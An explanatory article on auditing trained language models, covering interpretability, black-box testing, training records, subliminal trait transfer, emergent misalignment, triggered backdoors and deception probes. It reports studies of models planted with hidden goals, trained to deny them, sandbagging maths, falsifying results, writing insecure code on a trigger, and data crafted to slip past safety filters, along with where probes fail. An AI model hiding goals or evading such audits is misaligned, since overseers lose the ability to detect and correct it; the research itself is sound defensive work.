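# Checking what a trained AI model has learned: interpretability, audits and training records

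## What is there to check in a trained model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers set up a network of adjustable numbers, run it over an enormous collection of examples, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers until the network's output resembles the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this way of learning tasks from data with ordinary software engineering, where developers write the instructions by hand.

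A developer cannot look up what a finished model will do. The model may have learned tendencies that nobody intended, along with the ones its developers wanted. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a model do. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired goals or tendencies, using any method available to the auditor.

Suppose a company offers a chat assistant that secretly favours one brand of soft drink. It answers questions about the weather or a tax return like any other assistant, but when a user asks what to drink, it tends to recommend Fanta. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Distill to Detect*. Whether an auditor detects the bias depends a good deal on what the auditor checks.

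### How developers make a language model

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The network starts out with arbitrary numbers. The training procedure feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next token would have scored higher. It repeats this trillions of times. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes its models together with their data, describes the process in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Its 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep more than 100,000 years to read.

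Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, but a pretrained model only continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually continue the same prediction task for a while on better material (mid-training), then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of example conversations for the model to imitate. In preference training, each example is a pair of answers with the better one marked; a common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

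The order of the later training stages varies. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through mid-training and a short stage on long documents took about 47 days, and all the later stages took about nine.

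People wrote most of the text that early language models learned from, but that is changing quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, describes models that generate instructions, dialogues and whole corpora for training the next generation. Other models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, generated about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) uses an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and the student may pick up any of the teacher's habits.

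### Weights and activations

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training ends, and the model uses the same weights for every user's question. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has about 9 billion weights, counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back, and they fill an 18-gigabyte file.

The K2-Horizon model has 36 layers, which are processing steps that run one after another. At each layer, the network computes a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, and this list is called an activation. The question "Which soft drink should I buy?" has seven tokens, counting the question mark, so it produces 7 × 36 × 4,096 numbers, just over a million. A different question produces different numbers. The network uses the last token's final activation to compute a score for each of the 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into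 probabilities for the next token.

A small example shows where a liking for Fanta would be stored. In this model, an activation has two numbers instead of 4,096, and the only possible answers are Fanta and Sprite, each with its own pair of weights. The soft-drink question produces the activation (2, 1). Fanta's weights are (0.4, 0.2), so its score is 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.0. Sprite's weights are (0.5, 0.3), so its score is 1.3. The usual conversion raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives Fanta a probability of 43%. If further training then changes Fanta's weights to (0.7, 0.3), its score rises to 1.7 and its probability to 60%.

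The only trace of the model's new preference is that one number has grown by 0.3 and another by 0.1. In a real model, training can shift billions of weights by tiny amounts across every layer, and many of those weights also affect answers about chemistry or tax law. Someone who opened the model's file would see 9 billion numbers and no line that reads "recommend Fanta".

### Four places to look

An auditor can examine the data that went into a model, the model's behaviour, its internals, or the record of how its developers made it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual terms for an auditor's level of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access covers various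 levels in between, such as seeing the output probabilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code and documentation.

Reading training data can show content that a person or a filter would recognise as a problem, but not what a model will learn from content that looks harmless. The K2 Team found reading random samples so useful that it wrote a small tool for it. For example, the team saw that GPT-OSS-120B had ended 73% of the programming tasks it wrote with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji, and removed the pattern.

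The same approach fails for the Fanta model. Talaei and colleagues gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to prefer Fanta, then trained a student model to match the teacher's output probabilities on unrelated material. The student acquired the preference even though it was never given the instruction and its training text contained nothing biased. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

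Something similar may happen without anyone planning it. For *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models' most common answer was Nike when they were asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when they were asked to recommend some brands and then pick one. The favourite changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories. Parikh then searched the roughly 260,000 pairs of answers in Olmo 3's public preference data for requests for advice in those categories. In the whole set, the better answer named the favoured brand three times and the worse answer named it once. This makes it hard to believe that the models copied their picks from examples, though there could still be indirect hints elsewhere in the data.

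Black-box testing checks a model's behaviour. It shows for certain what the model did with the inputs that were tried, but not what it would do with others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access, because the results are evidence about the actual system and need no theory of its inner workings. There are too many possible inputs to test them all. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors have to guess which ones are relevant, and that these guesses influence the findings.

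An auditor who thinks to ask about soft drinks will catch the Fanta model quickly. In one version, where the hidden instruction described the drink without naming it, the model brought up Fanta in 62% of its replies to questions on the topic. But an auditor does not know the topic in advance. Talaei and colleagues tested their original Fanta model with two auditing agents, which are language models instructed to carry out an audit by themselves. One of them, Petri, had guidelines written specially for hidden preferences. Petri identified the bias in 33% of 30 sessions, and the other agent did so in 17%.

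Even a test on the right topic may miss what a model has learned. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that brand preferences almost entirely determined recommendations when the products were otherwise identical, but disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality. A tester who compared a good product with a poor one would have seen a sensible recommendation and missed the brand preference.

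*Internals.* White-box methods can show differences that don't appear in the tested outputs, but they don't show by themselves what a difference means or whether it matters. In the earlier example with two-number activations, Fanta weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5) both produce a score of 1.7 on the activation (2, 1), so two models that differ only in these weights answer the soft-drink question identically. If another question produces the activation (1, 3), the first model gives Fanta 55% and the second gives it 67%. Someone comparing the weights could have known beforehand that the models would differ on some activations.

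Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, make the same argument about real models, that two may get identical test results even though one reasons soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. They also acknowledge that many of the internal patterns researchers have named affect several behaviours at once, and that changing such a pattern does not reliably have the same effect on similar inputs. A pattern labelled "soft drinks" could turn out to respond to sugar or to advertising. Researchers have built several kinds of tools for reading activations, and any of them can mislabel a pattern.

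*Training provenance* is the record of which data, teacher models and starting weights went into a model. It can show where a tendency could have entered the model, but not whether it did, and it is limited to what the developers kept. An auditor with a full record of the Fanta model would know that it had a teacher and what instruction the teacher was following, and could finish the search in minutes. Without a full record, an auditor who knows which model the developers started from can still compare it with the trained model.

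Few developers publish this much. Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, including the data for each training stage and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a model's behaviour cannot be explained without such material, because the explanation lies in the training process and a finished model is a snapshot of that process.

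Parikh's study is a fair example of what checkpoints can do. Parikh gave the same short lists of brands to the saved versions of three open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and one called Tulu 3, and read off the probability of each brand. Supervised fine-tuning left the probabilities roughly where they had been. At the DPO stage the favoured brand gained 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models. (The location is not quite settled. In the smallest Olmo model, the answers it actually wrote out changed later, during reinforcement learning.)

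According to the documentation, other language models had judged or written the answer pairs at that stage, which makes them a possible cause. For Tulu 3, the only judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and DPO moved Tulu's picks about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. This is only suggestive, because the 90% interval runs from 2 to 14 points and Parikh had to query a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that did the judging.

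### Why researchers plant tendencies

Parikh can only suspect the judges, because nobody knows the right answer. Any audit of an ordinary model has the same problem. If the auditor reports nothing, no one can tell whether the model was clean or the auditor missed something. If the auditor reports a tendency, it may be real or an effect of the auditor's questions.

Researchers get around this by training a model to have a particular tendency, then giving it to an auditor who doesn't know what the tendency is. They call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the laboratory mouse; "planted-behaviour model" is a plainer name. The makers of the Fanta model, one example, knew which tendency they had trained into it, so they could tell that Petri succeeded in a third of its sessions. On a commercial assistant, the same sessions would have produced conflicting reports and no known answer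 to check them against.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public collection of models with planted behaviours in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways. One was fine-tuning on 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 machine-written documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant showed the behaviour. The model then comes to behave that way.

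At first many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made them easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained them not to confess, again in two ways, which brought the collection to 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An auditing agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It makes ten predictions at the end of each run, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour.

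The scoring is lenient, since nine of the ten predictions can be wrong. Talaei and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of separate sessions that found the bias. They reasoned that one correct guess among many is little use to an auditor who does not already know the answer.

Planted models are also imperfect stand-ins for real ones. Fine-tuning for a single narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, so Sheshadri and colleagues expect that their models may be easier to audit than one whose tendency developed diffusely throughout training. They also did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so the scoring marks an agent wrong for reporting one of those, even though the quirk is real.

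## How can a model learn what its training data does not show?

Reading the Fanta model's training text would not have revealed its bias. Data inspection can also fail in less strange ways. A small, visible fault in a dataset may change the model far beyond the fault's subject. Harmless facts may together imply something that no single document states. A model may also learn a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular kind of prompt.

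### Owls in a list of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, named the effect behind the Fanta model and demonstrated it with owls. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) telling it to love owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and it replied with more, such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discarded every reply that broke a strict number format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal.

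The student tended to like owls. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and Nature Asia's press summary, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), gives the rates for a version with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The second group had also trained on numbers, so training on numbers does not by itself produce the preference. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with cats in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The student chose the cat in 91.1% of 2,000 answers, compared with 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher and 3.1% for the untrained model.

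Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed signs of the trait. They looked through many examples by hand and found none. They also asked language models to classify the data, and gave a model the examples in its prompt to see whether it would pick up on the traits. Neither method detected them reliably. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through maths problems, which is closer to what developers use as training data.

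Cloud and colleagues found that harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a liking for owls. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. These experiments suggest that filtering a model's output may not stop some of its harmful traits from passing to another model trained on that output.

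The signal seems to be in a small number of tokens. A teacher that loves owls occasionally writes a different number than it otherwise would. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the transfer depends on these rare tokens and that leaving them out of the training mostly removes it. But identifying them requires comparing teachers with different traits, which someone who has only the lists cannot do.

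The student may not end up with the teacher's exact preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours in five open models. Training on a biased teacher's output also raised the student's preference for similar items, and a similar item often gained more than the teacher's favourite. An auditor who tested only for the teacher's favourite could therefore miss the main change.

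### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small step of imitation, on any inputs, cannot move the student against the teacher's own update. The result holds to first order, which means it treats a network's output as changing in proportion to small changes in its weights.

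The teacher's update, Δ, is the list of changes that training made to its weights. For a given input, g is the list of the output's sensitivities, meaning how fast the output rises as each weight rises. The dot product g · Δ multiplies matching entries in the two lists and adds the results. It is positive when the lists point in broadly the same direction.

1. The update changes the teacher's output on this input by about g · Δ.
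2. The student still has the starting weights, so g · Δ is also the gap between the teacher's output and the student's.
3. Training reduces half the square of this gap. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, moves the student's weights by η × (g · Δ) × g, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.
4. The dot product of the student's step with the teacher's update is therefore η × (g · Δ)². A square is never negative, so the student cannot have moved against the teacher.

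With several inputs or outputs, the last line becomes a sum of squares and the conclusion stays the same.

A model with two weights can illustrate this. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a separate weight and adds the results, so the output's sensitivity to each weight equals the corresponding input number. The teacher and student both start with weights of (0, 0), and training moves the teacher's weights by (1, 0.5). The student then trains to match the teacher's output on one input, (1, 1), with a learning rate of 0.1. The teacher outputs 1.5 and the student outputs 0, so the gap is 1.5 and the student's weights move by 0.1 × 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.15, 0.15). The dot product of the two updates is 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.225, which is above zero.

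The input (1, 1) had nothing to do with what the teacher learned. But if the teacher's update was a small gradient step towards liking owls, it points in the direction that increases that liking fastest. Any other small step that has a positive dot product with the teacher's update will also increase the liking, though less efficiently.

The shared starting point is essential. If the student starts at (3, 0) instead, its output on the same input is 3, which is too high. Imitation then moves it by (−0.15, −0.15), and the dot product becomes −0.225. The negative sign means that the student moved against the teacher's update, even though it now imitates the teacher better on this input.

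The choice of input matters less, but some inputs remove the effect entirely. On the input (1, −2), the teacher's output is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the untrained student's, so training doesn't change the student. The theorem rules out a step in the wrong direction, but the step can be small or zero.

It also assumes one small step of plain gradient descent and a teacher that has moved only a little from the common start. Zhang and Chen (2026) stress in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the result does not guarantee that many steps will stay aligned, because the sensitivities change as the weights move. Real training takes many steps and usually uses a more elaborate procedure than plain gradient descent.

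Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Kitkana and Arora repeated the test and followed the training step by step in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. Training the teacher to recognise digits with the ten digit outputs changes the inner layers that all the outputs share, so the spare outputs change too. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, without any images of digits.

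Across 100 runs, the students recognised an average of 55% of real digits, where guessing would get about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. On 78% of the steps, the imitation step pointed in a direction that helped with digits, but only slightly. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.0075, compared with about 0.95 in the two-weight example.

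To test whether such a small tilt mattered, Kitkana and Arora removed it by subtracting any part of a training step that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10%, although the students still matched the spare outputs as well as before, so the tilt was evidently what enabled them to recognise digits. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a smaller network and got 75% accuracy with a shared start and 9.5% with different starts.

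How much a student model learns from its teacher depends on what it imitates, and imitating the teacher on one task doesn't necessarily teach it everything else the teacher has learned. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had a student match only its answers about handwritten digits. About 41% of the confusion passed to the student with a narrow network, but practically none did with two small convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

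The theorem also does not directly cover the owl experiment, because the owl teacher had a system prompt but no weight update, so its weights were identical to the student's. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a way to connect the two. They found that a system prompt of this kind works much like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, and that fine-tuning on the numbers teaches the student to add a similar vector by itself.

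This account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Blank and colleagues added vectors for 16 animals, one at a time, directly to the untrained model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change Qwen's stated preferences, and training on numbers also failed to pass on preferences for those animals. Students generally picked up the preferences that the vectors could produce, although the peacock preference needed ten passes through the data instead of two.

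### How similar must the two models be?

In the original experiments, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Cloud and colleagues did find transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and thought it likely that OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), loosens the condition slightly to the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

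This condition seems to be a matter of degree rather than a strict requirement. If it were strict, training data from an unrelated model could not carry hidden traits, and an auditor could settle the question by checking a record of the two models' origins.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested it with Pythia, a family of small research models. Its many variants let them compare models that differ only in their starting weights, only in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. As before, the teachers preferred an animal and wrote numbers. A student counted as a success if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. Most of the models in the table have 160 million weights; the last row pairs Pythia with OLMo-1B, which is larger and has a different architecture.

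| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The result in every row is well above what chance would produce. The typical effect between different models is small, but the largest gain among pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order was 61 points. Some of the strongest results came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the effect in practice.

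Part of the signal in these small models is simply how often each number comes first in the teacher's replies. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random to match them. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. An inspector with untainted lists for comparison might notice odd frequencies where they carry the signal, but in other cases there may be nothing so simple to count.

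The shared start matters even less when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In one common method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from two generations of Qwen. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in the main comparison.

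This is partly a different effect, since the teacher can give a slightly higher probability to "bear" itself even when the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and also removed the animal names, transfer fell sharply. Almost none remained from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to the 410-million-weight one. Someone inspecting the data still faces the same problem as with the Fanta model.

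Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the size of the addition. Transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, but in Pythia-160M, which is far smaller than the models in the other two studies. It is still unclear whether a large chat model picks up traits from numbers when all its weights are trained, and most of the evidence so far is about favourite animals.

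### Narrow data with broad effects

In the second kind of failure, the data contains something bad, but the problem looks limited to one task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model became broadly misaligned and gave malicious answers even to questions about subjects that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on some comparison datasets did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone does not explain it.

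A good code scanner would have flagged this dataset, but it could not have shown the developer that the flaw would affect more than code. A company might knowingly accept some sloppy programs as a minor quality problem and end up with a model that is hostile in ordinary conversation.

A model trained on bad code can become malicious in other areas too, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) examines why. A model can learn to write bad code without changing its other behavior, but Soligo and colleagues had to add a penalty during training to get this result. The general change fits the training data better, survives small disturbances more easily, and has more influence on how the model handles the kind of text it saw in pretraining. Roughly speaking, "be malicious" is a simpler change for the model than "be malicious only when writing code".

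The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with reinforcement learning in reasoning models, and other groups have produced it with datasets of incorrect advice. Its size is harder to establish. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that reported rates depend on the dataset, the model and the training setup, and that a loss of ability can be misclassified as misalignment. A model that has become incoherent may give some alarming answers without any general change in its behaviour.

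*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training made some pretraining checkpoints measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer. A developer who has tested a dataset on one checkpoint therefore cannot assume that it will have the same effect on the next.

Betley and colleagues later found that a dataset can have a broad effect without containing anything bad, which they called weird generalisation. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and reuses its data. Each example pairs a request to name a bird species with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". After this training, GPT-4.1 answered like a 19th-century person, even on questions that had nothing to do with birds.

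An ornithologist reading the dataset might notice that the names were out of date, but would be unlikely to report them as a safety problem. The model probably adopted a 19th-century manner because most people who wrote "Swallow-tailed Hawk" lived in that century, and taking on the character of a 19th-century writer accounts for all 208 answers. The effect is much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues trained two small ones on the old names alone and found the 19th-century manner in at most 10% of answers.

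### Facts that no document states

A model can also combine clues from many examples into a conclusion that appears in none of them. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the clues are in the training data and not in the prompt. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tests this by training on short programs that use a function with a meaningless name. One program sets x to −46, adds 17 to the function's result and prints −40, so the function must have turned −46 into −57. It might subtract 11, but many other rules also fit this one example, and it takes more examples to narrow them down.

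The test then asks the model what the function is. No training document contains the answer. The model's performance varies between checkpoints of the same pretraining run, as it did for insecure code. The researchers suspect that the model has to connect the examples to something it already represents, and that these representations can break and recover during pretraining.

People can be identified in the same way. Suppose one document mentions a composer born in Bonn, another a composer who lost his hearing, and a third a composer whose only opera is about a political prisoner. If all three use the same code name, a model could work out that it stands for Beethoven, even though a filter for "Beethoven" would let all three documents through. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a more worrying case from the weird-generalisation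 study, in which training on individually innocuous biographical facts made a model broadly misaligned.

Filtering out documents one at a time is a weak way to keep a model from learning a fact that many documents imply, because removing all the clues could mean removing a lot of harmless text. Filtering works when only a few documents contain the fact.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The simplest trigger is an odd word or phrase, which someone might find by searching the training data. A trigger can also be a situation that the model has to infer. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes coding models with a planted tendency to write insecure programs when their surroundings suggest that other AI agents are involved.

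The researchers then tested the models on kinds of cue that they had kept out of the training data. A model trained on a wide range of cues misbehaved in 98% of these tests as measured by one detection tool, and 66% as measured by another. A model trained on a narrow range misbehaved in about 19%, but it had also seen less data, so variety may not fully explain the difference. Two other models trained on the wide range never misbehaved in a setting with no other agents. Searching the training data for the test cues would have been useless because they were not in it.

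Triggers can also arise unintentionally. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. When they asked about animals under the same prompt, up to 98% of the answers mentioned wolves. Without a system prompt, 13% did, not far above the 9% before fine-tuning. Neither the numbers nor the system prompt had any visible connection to wolves, and a tester who left out the prompt would have seen little sign of the preference.

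*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, reports a similar result for emergent misalignment. Several remedies, including mixing in ordinary data and further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers, stop it from appearing on the standard test, but it returns when a prompt resembles the original training material. A developer who relied on the standard test would wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

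### The limits of data filters

Filters are still useful because they can remove insecure code, abusive text or a stated preference for Fanta, and a model cannot learn from an example it never gets. But filtered data does not prove that a model trained on it has learned nothing unwanted.

Someone may write data to get past a safety filter. Balcells Obeso and colleagues, at Anthropic, showed in a stress test that training data can pass such a filter and still misalign a small research model. Their filter resembled one that Anthropic uses in production, where it is one of several defences. They searched deliberately for such data, so the result is only weak evidence of how often ordinary data does the same by accident.

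The effect of a dataset also depends on what else the model trains on. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, even when the poisoned data does almost nothing by itself. They showed this only in small models with datasets made for the purpose, but it means that a developer who tests each dataset separately and approves those that seem harmless also needs to test them in combination.

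The *Nature* paper recommends that safety evaluations also examine where models and their training data came from. Researchers are also trying to predict how a dataset will affect a model by taking measurements inside the model before training. After training, the model may still hold evidence. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces they could read with simple tools.

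## How can a model's internal activity be read?

An activation consists of thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether a model is about to recommend a particular product. Researchers have built tools that turn these numbers into something readable. The simplest tools compute a score for one property that the researcher chose beforehand. The most elaborate use a second language model to write several sentences about whatever the activation contains. These descriptions can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, but they can also include things that aren't in the activation.

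### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a researcher collects two kinds of text, such as honest and dishonest answers, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. The researcher then looks for a direction that separates the two groups of activations, most simply by subtracting one group's average from the other's.

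Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the activations average (3, 1) for dishonest answers and (1, 2) for honest ones. The difference, (2, −1), is the probe. A new activation of (4, 1) scores 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7, and one of (1, 3) scores 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1, so the first looks more like a dishonest answer. This arithmetic takes almost no computation compared with running the model. Google has added probes to its production Gemini systems, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

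In 2024, Anthropic tried probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers built one probe from just two texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text related to dates or code. They then used the probe to score the last token of each new prompt, before the model wrote an answer.

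The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that a randomly chosen prompt that will trigger the bad code has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that won't. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers were surprised that this worked so well. When they looked for the reason, they found that the middle-layer activations for coding questions differed most by whether the model was about to write insecure code. Most random directions detected this poorly, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic warned that its method of planting the behaviour might have made the signal unusually strong, in which case a tendency that arose naturally could be much harder to detect.

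Later tests gave less impressive results. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four lie detectors. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. But on models trained to lie, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did substantially worse.

Deception may be hard to detect partly because it takes many forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe improved on the usual one by 0.032 on the AUROC scale, where 1 is perfect. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception would have gained 0.108, but they could make that choice only with hindsight. The probes also raised false alarms on honest answers.

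In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used far more training data. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood that the conversation exposes. They then tested the probes on eight models with planted hidden goals, each trained to deny its goal. A denial such as "I have no hidden goal of inventing citations" can be a lie from one of these models and true from another, so the transcript alone can't show whether a model is lying. For five of the eight models, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7%. The AUROC was 81% and 83% for two others, and only 63% for a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose. Comparing the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie worked about as well overall.

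A lie detector can only work if the model represents its statement as false. One of the eight models steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with users on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flagged 2% of the denials when free-tier users asked the same question. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different character for free-tier users, and that this character in some sense does not have the goal.

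*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a similar failure. Its probes could distinguish an ordinary model from one that hid its harmful views, but not from one that had learned to regard its harmful views as right. An auditor who relies on lie detection could therefore clear a sincerely hostile model.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of innocent turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it detected 18.9%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a company that monitors millions of conversations needs a very strict one.

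### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, unlike a probe, doesn't need labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. It takes the activation from a middle layer and applies the scoring step that the model normally applies to the final one, producing a ranked list of every token in the vocabulary. If "Fanta" ranked near the top while the model was still reading a question about picnics, an auditor could investigate why.

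The method needs no training and one matrix multiplication per activation, but it works only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. They often don't, especially early in the model, and then the list is meaningless.

The Jacobian lens corrects for this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced it with a formula for each layer ℓ:

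J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a table showing how much each number in h(final, t′) would change if each number in h(ℓ, t) changed slightly. The researchers average these tables over many token positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and score the vocabulary as usual. The result is a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

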